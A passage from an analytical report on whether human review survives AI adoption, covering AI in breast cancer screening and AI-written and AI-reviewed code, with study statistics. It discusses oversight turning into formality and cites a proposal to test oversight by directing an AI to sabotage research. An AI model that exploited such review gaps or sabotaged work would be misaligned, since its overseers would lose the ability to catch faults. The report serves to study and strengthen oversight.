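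The trial's three main outcomes were radiologists' workload, cancer detection and recalls. Workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI strategy was superior on this outcome. Recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The non-inferiority margin was 5%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, so the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

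All the extra recalls behind that failure came from mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, since a mammogram that nobody reads can't lead to a recall. Letting the AI clear mammograms alone therefore had little to do with it. The local rules may have contributed. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, reports that the programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, without arbitration. This is the polyarchy described earlier, which lets through more recalls, both justified and unjustified. The extra recalls found cancer about as often as the others, since roughly 13% of recalled women had cancer under both strategies.

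Clearing mammograms automatically can miss cancers that standard reading would find. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but it missed 24 that standard reading found. The AI had cleared 11 of those 24 as low-risk. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. Two radiologists had read the other 13 with AI support and still missed them.

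Eleven cancers among 19,917 cleared mammograms is about one in 1,800. Cancers this rare are hard to find with the random audits recommended earlier, because a programme would have to re-read about 1,800 cleared mammograms to have a good chance of finding even one, and the auditor might overlook it. Interval cancers are a better check, though a slower one. They can't be used that way in this paired study, because if standard reading found a cancer that the AI had cleared, the woman was treated and the cancer never became an interval cancer. Elías-Cabot and colleagues say that a programme without human review of these mammograms would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

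### AI checks a human "normal"

The German safety net mentioned earlier works in the opposite order, with a radiologist reading the mammogram first. If the radiologist judges it normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, the software displays an alert and marks the area, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of this safety net at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study covered 461,818 women, and at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 of them.

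| What happened to the alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Radiologists saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologists accepted it | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| The woman had cancer | 204 |

More than a third of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women in the study. Some of these 204 cancers might have been found without the alert, because a second radiologist was reading the same mammogram independently. Even so, the alert led radiologists to detect one cancer for every 11 times they saw it, which makes it a productive check.

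The 1,156 rejected alerts are harder to judge. If none of those women had cancer, the radiologists kept everything useful that the AI offered. If 5% did, the radiologists kept 204 of 262 cancers, or 78%. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet followed these women for long enough to know how many had cancer. The radiologist who accepted or rejected each alert had also just called the mammogram normal. Agudo and colleagues advised against this arrangement after their experiments with mock criminal cases.

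PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, which complicates the comparison with standard reading. They could see beforehand which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the usual software had a better zoom and made consensus meetings easier. The group without AI therefore ended up with more of the suspicious mammograms. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and give more weight to the kinds of cases that radiologists read sometimes with the AI viewer and sometimes without it.

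After this adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7), and the recall rate was slightly lower (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). Without the adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical method. The researchers tested the method in several ways and got similar results. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

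The "normal" tags also meant that the radiologists' first judgement was not fully independent of the AI. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms, but automation bias may have led them to miss others.

In a smaller study in Aberdeen, Scotland, the check came later and other people did it. In de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two human readers and, where necessary, arbiters first reached a decision without seeing any AI output. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the case, two or three people reviewed it again. The AI, a product called Mia, flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women for this extra review. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. In four of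 those 11 cases, arbiters had already considered the mammogram and decided against a recall.

The check found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, similar to the 0.8 found by the German safety net. But it took 122 flags to find each cancer, compared with 11 alerts in Germany. Much of this difference comes from the threshold, the score above which the AI raises a flag. Vara was set to flag about 1.5% of mammograms, whereas Mia flagged 12% of women even after the human readers had removed the cases they wanted to recall. Most reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, the reviewers had compared the image with an earlier mammogram and seen no notable change.

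### AI as the second reader, with people arbitrating

Warren and colleagues studied what happens when AI replaces the second reader and people settle the disagreements. They analysed the mammograms of 45,602 women, out of 50,000 from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. Nearly all the others were left out because the AI could not read that type of case, such as women with breast implants. One arm of the study used the decisions of the two original human readers, and the other used the first reader's decision and that of a Google AI system. When a case needed arbitration under the centre's own rules, a pair of readers examined it afresh and decided whether to recall the woman. In total, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. The study did not affect the women's care, because they had been screened years before.

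The researchers knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis in the 39 months after screening. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. "Flagged" means that at least one of the two readers, human or AI, recommended recalling the woman.

| When doctors found the cancer | Women | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
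|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Before the next screening | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

When AI replaced one of the two human readers, the pair flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration, about twice as many as two humans did. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still flagged, compared with 5.9% for two humans. Counting interval and next-round cancers together, the pair with AI correctly flagged 73 more than two humans did before arbitration, but only ten more after it.

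The final results with AI were non-inferior to those without it. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. These sensitivities look low because they count cancers that appeared up to three years later, many of which no reader could have seen. The first row of the table favours the human readers, since a cancer counted as "screen-detected" only if they had originally flagged it.

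### Why arbiters overruled correct flags

The arbiters overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. Experts who took no part in the arbitration marked where the cancer was in 84 of these women. In 24 of the 84, the AI had marked the right place and nothing else. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one harmless area. In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it had marked the wrong place.

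An arbiter who dismisses a mark on healthy tissue has judged that tissue correctly, even if the woman has cancer somewhere else. So the 32.4% overstates what the AI could have added. By itself, the AI flagged 27% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the right spot in only 16%. For cancers found at the next screening, the figures were 29% and 15%. A recall based on the wrong spot might still have led to a diagnosis by luck, because further tests can reveal more than the original image.

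The more troubling cases are the 44 women whose only known cancer the AI had marked correctly. Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why arbiters rejected flags like these. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbiters could see that an area hadn't changed since the last screening, and they knew that the AI did not use earlier images. False marks may also have distracted them or made the AI seem unreliable. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer.

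Many of the cancers may also have been too faint for anyone to confirm. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases, even though they knew every woman had later been diagnosed. If an AI flags such a mammogram, an arbiter has to trust a warning that the image doesn't appear to support.

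The arbiters also overruled the AI in 2,307 women who did not have cancer. If they had accepted every flag, they would have recalled about 25 more healthy women for each of the 93 cancers. Among the women they did recall in the AI arm, there were four without cancer for each one with it. The arbiters were therefore right to be sceptical of the AI's flags on the whole, but they had trouble telling which ones to accept.

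Some evidence suggests that radiologists are stricter with AI than with each other. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women that also tested AI as an independent reader. Radiologists discussed flagged mammograms at a consensus meeting, including those that only the AI had flagged. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by AI alone and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% after a radiologist's flag. Every 1,000 AI flags therefore led to about 46 recalls and ten detected cancers, compared with about 142 recalls and five detected cancers for every 1,000 flags by a radiologist.

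The reviewers at the meetings thus seem to have required stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. They may have been right not to accept more of them, because the flags they rejected may have been much weaker than those they accepted. Only follow-up of the women they didn't recall could show whether they were right.

Hiding which reader was the AI might make arbiters more even-handed, but Warren and colleagues could not do this because the AI's marks were on the images and the human readers' notes were on paper. They suggest giving arbiters a confidence value for each mark, including earlier mammograms in the AI's analysis, and telling readers later which flags turned out to be cancer. A programme could also recall women without arbitration when the AI's confidence value is extremely high.

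### How much work a second-reader AI saves

Replacing one of two readers with AI halves the number of initial human readings, but it also creates more disagreements. In Warren's study, arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they rose by 142%. The other centre already arbitrated every proposed recall, so arbitrations there rose by only 22%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 40%.

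A companion study used the same AI on a larger group of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, initial readings fell by 46%, including those the AI could not process, while arbitration readings rose by 60%. Reading time fell by 32%.

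The simulation also predicted that about 18% more cancers would be found. When people arbitrated the cases in Warren's study, they found no significant increase, with 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm. The women and methods in the two studies weren't exactly the same, but a forecast of what AI will add as a second reader is of little use until people have arbitrated the cases it flags.

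The workload forecast also depends on the threshold. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 London sites in 2023, without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. At the two services that ran these sites, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, more than twice the first human readers' rates. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been the second reader at the original setting, the extra flags would have gone to arbitration. Someone therefore has to monitor the recall rate continually, although it varied so much from week to week that a real change would be hard to spot.

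Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed different ways of using AI and concluded that replacing the second reader "may simply displace labour to the arbitration room". They found that triage designs consistently halved radiologists' screening workload. But *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload in Norway, because a reading takes just 30 to 60 seconds and radiologists also do other work, such as examining women with symptoms. Some NHS services let radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration, so using AI as the second reader there would save radiographers' time but take up more of radiologists' time.

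### AI as the first reader

In an experiment in Strasbourg, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first readings made by either an AI called Breast-SlimView or one of five other radiologists. The experiment, reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each of the four reviewers assessed all 220 women. They saw the first reader's marks, could confirm, remove or add to them, and made the final decision. Chance determined whether the first reading came from a radiologist or the AI, and whether the reviewer was told which.

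| First reader | Accuracy of first reading | Accuracy of final decision | Sensitivity of final decision | Specificity of final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first. But the reviewers improved the AI's readings by nearly seven percentage points and hardly improved the radiologists', partly because the AI had made more mistakes for them to correct. Even after the researchers accounted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading. If reviewers corrected 20% of human mistakes, for example, they would correct about 35% of the AI's.

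Reviewers also corrected more mistakes when they knew who had made the first reading, 19.1% compared with 13.6%. This runs against the usual worry that people defer to machines. These reviewers had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which may have made them more cautious.

Most of their corrections removed false alarms, but their scepticism also led them, on 13 occasions, to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. They never dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked. The London arbiters also rejected some real cancers along with thousands of false alarms.

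The experiment doesn't show that AI is generally a worse first reader, because a better product or a different threshold might have reversed the result. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than the readers did. The reviewers also had no earlier mammograms to consult. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the software.

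The high proportion of cancers in the Strasbourg study probably changed how people read the mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists had flagged 34% of a set of 758 mammograms during ordinary screening. When other radiologists read the same mammograms in a study where half the women had cancer, they flagged 59% without AI. After adjusting the Strasbourg results to a normal cancer rate, Sossavi and colleagues estimated that 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled with AI first and 168 with a radiologist first. In MASAI, about 21 of every 1,000 women were recalled. The comparison between the two Strasbourg estimates is more informative than either estimate alone.

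### Separating position from threshold and software

Detection rose by 15% to 29% in the three studies where radiologists could act on the AI's marks or alerts while reading. It rose by only 4% in ScreenTrustCAD and by a statistically insignificant amount in Warren's study, where the AI replaced a reader and other people had to agree with its flags. One possible explanation is that radiologists make better use of the AI's marks when they see them while reading than when they have to settle a disagreement between the AI and another reader. A simpler one is that replacing a reader also loses the cancers the second human would have found, so the AI has to make up for those before it can increase detection.

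Differences in software and thresholds could also explain part of the pattern. MASAI and AITIC used the same version of Transpara, but PRAIM, ScreenTrustCAD and Warren's study each used a different company's product. Versions of the same product can also differ. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that Transpara 1.7 gave the highest risk score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculated a combined result for three prospective trials, including MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, but advised readers not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

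The Aberdeen study comes closest to isolating the effect of position, because de Vries and colleagues compared 17 arrangements with the same AI and the same women. The table compares four of them with routine double reading. Only the extra check was used in practice, and the rest were simulated.

| How the programme uses the AI | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader if it agrees with the first that the mammogram is normal | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
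| Replaces the second reader if it agrees with the first either way | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Checks every decision not to recall | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader on agreed normals, and checks decisions not to recall | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The first arrangement saves work, the third finds cancers, and the last does both by using some of the saved time for the extra check. The 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each extra flag. If three people reviewed each one, the saving would be 19%.

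The threshold mattered less than the position, at least over the range the researchers tested. With a stricter threshold, the extra check would have found 10 additional cancers instead of 11, and recalls would have risen by 9.3% instead of 11.3%. But the four arrangements in the table don't all use the same threshold, so comparing them doesn't completely separate the effect of position from the effect of threshold.

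The simulations also assume that people would read the same way whatever the AI's role. The London arbitrations and the way German radiologists switched software when they saw the AI's tags both give reason to doubt that. A trial could test the assumption by keeping the software and threshold fixed, randomly assigning women to different arrangements, and recording every flag that a person rejected. It would have to follow those women until at least their next screening.

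## Whether review survives rising volume in code review

When a software company adopts AI, it has more changes to review because the AI writes them, whereas a breast screening programme that adopts AI still screens the same number of women. The first check on each change may also become weaker. Programmers used to judge for themselves whether a change was ready, but a developer can now submit an AI agent's work without reading it, which leaves the reviewer as the first person to look at it.

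### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

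The average active developer at the company submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The researchers estimate that a developer's own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

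The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, with people commenting on about 39% of pull requests at first and about 21% by the end. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, so its counts are approximate.

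| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Commented reviews rose from 39 to 65, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per person barely increased. The study's figures for individuals are consistent with this. The median reviewer still commented about three times a month but silently approved about twice as many pull requests. People seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, and most of the extra volume received either a silent approval or no human review.

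A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment because it is sound. But longer changes normally attract more comments, so the fall in comments is hard to explain unless reviewers were reading less closely or the AI had already raised the obvious points.

Careful review also became slower. Before volume rose, 90% of pull requests that received human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

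### Why stable merge and revert rates are weak evidence

The company's usual measures barely reflected the change. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly.

The merge rate depends on both the quality of the code and how strict the reviewers are. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 100 of them with a serious bug, and reviewers stop 60 of the faulty changes and 40 sound ones. Later, 160 of every 1,000 changes have a serious bug, but reviewers have less time and again stop 60 faulty changes and 40 sound ones. The merge rate is 90% both times, but the number of faulty changes merged per 1,000 rises from 40 to 100.

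Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. But, like an appeal, a revert requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it. This may take longer if fewer people have read the code. When volume is growing quickly, the revert rate also looks low because some of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when fewer changes were merged.

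Developers can also repair a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

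He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their measures could have missed defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after the increase, without telling them which period each came from.

### Who reviews agents' work in public repositories

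Many software projects keep their code in public repositories on GitHub, where researchers can see who reviewed what. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them.

That figure mostly reflects the kind of repository. In repositories where the researchers could compare agents with people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the people's. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests in these repositories and 31% of the human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, 74% of the agents' pull requests had no review.

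Reviewers gave agents' pull requests a different kind of attention, though. About a quarter of the human comments on them were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% of comments on human-written pull requests.

Human review of agents' work may even have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, which is the usual rate for human-written ones. This is the opposite of what happened inside the company.

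Whether agents' work gets independent review more often than people's depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Independent review is more common for agents' work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less common if they count as an author checking their own work. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which covers 25,264 agent-written pull requests, also found that the same developer usually reviewed and modified an agent's work.

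In this report's terms, that developer is doing the first pass. This is better than submitting the work unread, but there is no second tier unless someone else also reviews it.

Even where people still review code, they leave fewer comments per line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organisations working on AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, so a simple count of reviews would have missed most of the decline.

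Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying that by the fall in comments per line suggests each contributor's work received about as many comments as before, or slightly more. The calculation mixes a median with an overall rate, but it fits the company's experience that reviewers comment at a fixed pace. AI may also write longer code to do the same job, which would lower comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful.

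### How AI reviewers compare with people

AI review would make up for less thorough human review if it found the same problems. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human review in 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code from 300 projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did this too, but they also asked what a change was for, discussed how to test it and explained how the project worked.

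Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those from AI. The AI suggestions they adopted made the code longer and more complex. Some of the suggestions they didn't adopt may have been correct, because a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague. At least 85% of the conversations that an agent started ended after its first comment. The data end in November 2025, and AI reviewers have improved rapidly since then.

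Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured that improvement. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug. On 1,000 tasks from public repositories, the best agent released by February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs, and the best in July, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%.

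The July agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge and 64.2% of those people found only afterwards. The second figure is the stronger argument for AI review, since those bugs had got past the project's checks. But the test doesn't count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Agents did considerably worse on 800 tasks from one company's private code, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. They were also weaker on large, varied changes.

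Finding a bug is useful only if someone acts on it, just as correct flags in breast screening did not help when arbiters dismissed them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

Pull requests reviewed only by AI are less likely to be merged than those reviewed only by people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found merge rates of 45% for 281 pull requests that only AI had commented on and 68% for 1,176 that only people had. The paper attributes part of the difference to noise, because on most of the abandoned pull requests, fewer than a third of the AI comments contained words associated with important problems. But it did not run the same test on the merged ones. Some pull requests may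 also have received no human comments and gone unmerged because maintainers had no interest in the change.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. It compares three periods in each project: before AI reviewers, with AI reviewers that only write comments, and with agents that can also look through the project and run tools. In two of the three groups of projects, decisions became 2.5 and 4.5 days faster per thousand lines of code in the last period. Decision speed did not change significantly in the group that had adopted AI reviewers earliest and most heavily.

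Review quality did not improve, but the researchers measured it by "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process, and did not count bugs. The smell that increased most was relying on the same reviewer for at least half of an author's pull requests. It affected 16% of pull requests that only people reviewed and more than half of those involving AI. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request will trigger this warning however good its comments are. The result raises concern about repeated blind spots but does not show that more bugs got through.

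### When AI reviews code that AI wrote

AI often reviews AI-written code without any human comment. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with people, 41% of all agent-written pull requests had reviews only from AI. The comparison of comments by Zhong and colleagues included 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the author and reviewer were the same product. The true number of these conversations was probably higher, because the researchers counted code as human-written if it came from a person's account.

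An AI reviewer may repeat the author's mistake if both misunderstood the task in the same way or worked from the same faulty information. Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents trusted misleading descriptions of changes or misleading comments in the code. If an AI wrote both the code and the description, its misunderstanding can pass straight to the reviewer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose team wanted people to use the same written instructions for building code as for reviewing it. That saves work and keeps the code consistent, but an error in the instructions will affect both the code and its review.

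Suppose AI-written code contains 100 bugs and an AI reviewer normally catches 72% of bugs, leaving 28. If 40 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it will miss those 40, catch about 43 of the other 60, and leave 57. The test by Yang and colleagues can't show how large this effect is, because its pull requests date from 2015 to 2026 and people wrote many of them. A test of AI reviewing AI would need bugs from agents' code, with separate results for reviewers from the same company as the agent and from a different one.

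Using a different company's model should help, but only partly. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors were more closely correlated between two companies' models than between people and a model. A human reviewer may also have information that neither model has, such as what the customer asked for. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said they now put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

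An AI reviewer might also prefer code that resembles its own. Yang and colleagues guarded against a similar bias in their scoring by taking a majority vote of judges from three companies. The judges agreed almost perfectly, but they only had to decide whether a comment described a known bug. Deciding whether a design is good leaves much more room for preference. A team could test an AI reviewer for this bias by giving it pairs of equally sound changes, one by the same model and one by a person, without saying who wrote them.

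People at AI companies may have little choice but to rely on AI reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have to ask one AI model to read another's output, and that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

### Approving without looking

When an AI summarises a change before anyone else comments, the human review can become a formality. In the million-pull-request study, Zhong and colleagues looked at two common patterns, one in which an agent commented first and one with several agents. In 75% to 95% of these pull requests, an agent posted a summary and a person then replied with one short comment. One such comment read, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

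Habit may also weaken review. Agarwal and colleagues describe research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' pull requests over time and commented less. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved enough to justify the change.

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command or deleting a file. A developer who answers dozens of these requests a day has the same reason to stop reading them as a reviewer with a long queue. But a high approval rate would not prove inattention, just as the 95% agreement between Spanish police and VioGén did not. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful developer will approve 98 of them.

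The more useful measure is how often people refuse requests they should refuse. A company could insert a few harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as airports do with fictional threats in X-ray images, and count how many people approve. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage research and checks whether the company's oversight systems detect it.

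### Deciding which changes people read

Organisations disagree about whether people need to read every change. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require human review of every pull request. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that people must not review code. A team can also send risky changes to people and let AI approve the rest. This is the division by difficulty described earlier, with the harm a bug could do counting as much as its likelihood.

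The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that people should concentrate on changes that are large and varied or that depend on distant parts of the project, because agents miss more bugs in them. Size alone is a poor measure of risk, since changing one line can expose every customer's data. A team could therefore reserve every change to certain parts of the code, such as logins and payments, for human review.

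Reviewers have also traditionally used the author's experience to judge how much scrutiny a change needs. This is less reliable when they can't tell how much of the change the author wrote or read. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects merged 84.8% of AI-assisted pull requests from people who had not previously owned any of the project's code, compared with about 73% from those who had. Without AI, projects merged a smaller share of pull requests from non-owners than from owners. Non-owners may have used AI for easier tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that their AI-assisted work got too little scrutiny.

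*Pomona* (2026) describes an AI agent at the financial data company Bloomberg that submits deliberately small improvements, mostly corrections to code that breaks style rules. A team might consider approving changes of this kind automatically. Over three months, one team accepted 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests, 25 of them with no comment or other interaction beyond the mandatory human review. The median time to close a pull request was just over two hours.

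Automatic approval would have saved the team most of those reviews, but it would also have merged the seven changes the team did not accept. Two of the seven had undesirable formatting, which does little harm. Thirty-nine pull requests are too few to show how often such a system would make a serious mistake.

The company that He and colleagues studied introduced automatic approval for some changes towards the end of the study. Many pull requests then waited less time for a person, but the effect on bugs is unknown, for the same reasons that the company's merge and revert rates are hard to interpret. A team that adopts automatic approval could have people review a random sample of the approved changes, and turn the system off if they find more than a set number of faults.

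### Giving reviewers less to do

Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to be enough on its own to help developers keep up with rising volume. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Most said AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than non-users did, perhaps because people with the longest queues were more likely to turn to AI.

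Another approach is to make authors do more before a reviewer sees the change. In the survey, developers reported which remedies they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. The last column, calculated from the first two, roughly shows how each remedy fared among developers who had used or seen it.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two | Top two, as a share of those with experience |
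|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the purpose and main decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The change must be ready, for example passing its tests | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| A limit on size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| A better way to choose which changes people review first | 17% | 8% | 47% |

Size limits look unpopular in the second column mainly because few developers had seen one. Those who had ranked them almost as high as self-review. The last column is only a rough guide, though, because a developer who has seen just two remedies will probably put both in the top two. The rankings are also opinions about what helped, and the researchers did not measure whether any remedy saved time or caught bugs.

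Size limits address a common complaint. In the survey, 47% of developers said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. But an author or an agent can get around a limit by splitting one large change into ten small ones, and a reviewer who sees each piece separately may miss how they fit together. The limit helps most if each piece makes sense on its own.

Self-review restores the first pass that AI had weakened, but only if authors read the code. Of the developers who answered, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. One engineering manager asks his team to run an AI reviewer before submitting anything, then asks the AI the same question himself to see whether they did. His check can show that the AI reviewed the change, but the author may still not understand it.

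### Testing whether people understand the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this understanding directly, through "comprehension audits" at companies that use AI to do AI research. An auditor chooses and studies a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a new way of training a model. The auditor then calls in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to an oral thesis defence.

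The team has to explain how the work is designed, why they made the main choices and how it can fail. They may use software to display the work, but not AI to produce answers. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if researchers in the field don't know.

If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the team's authority to release anything. It would not discipline individuals, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

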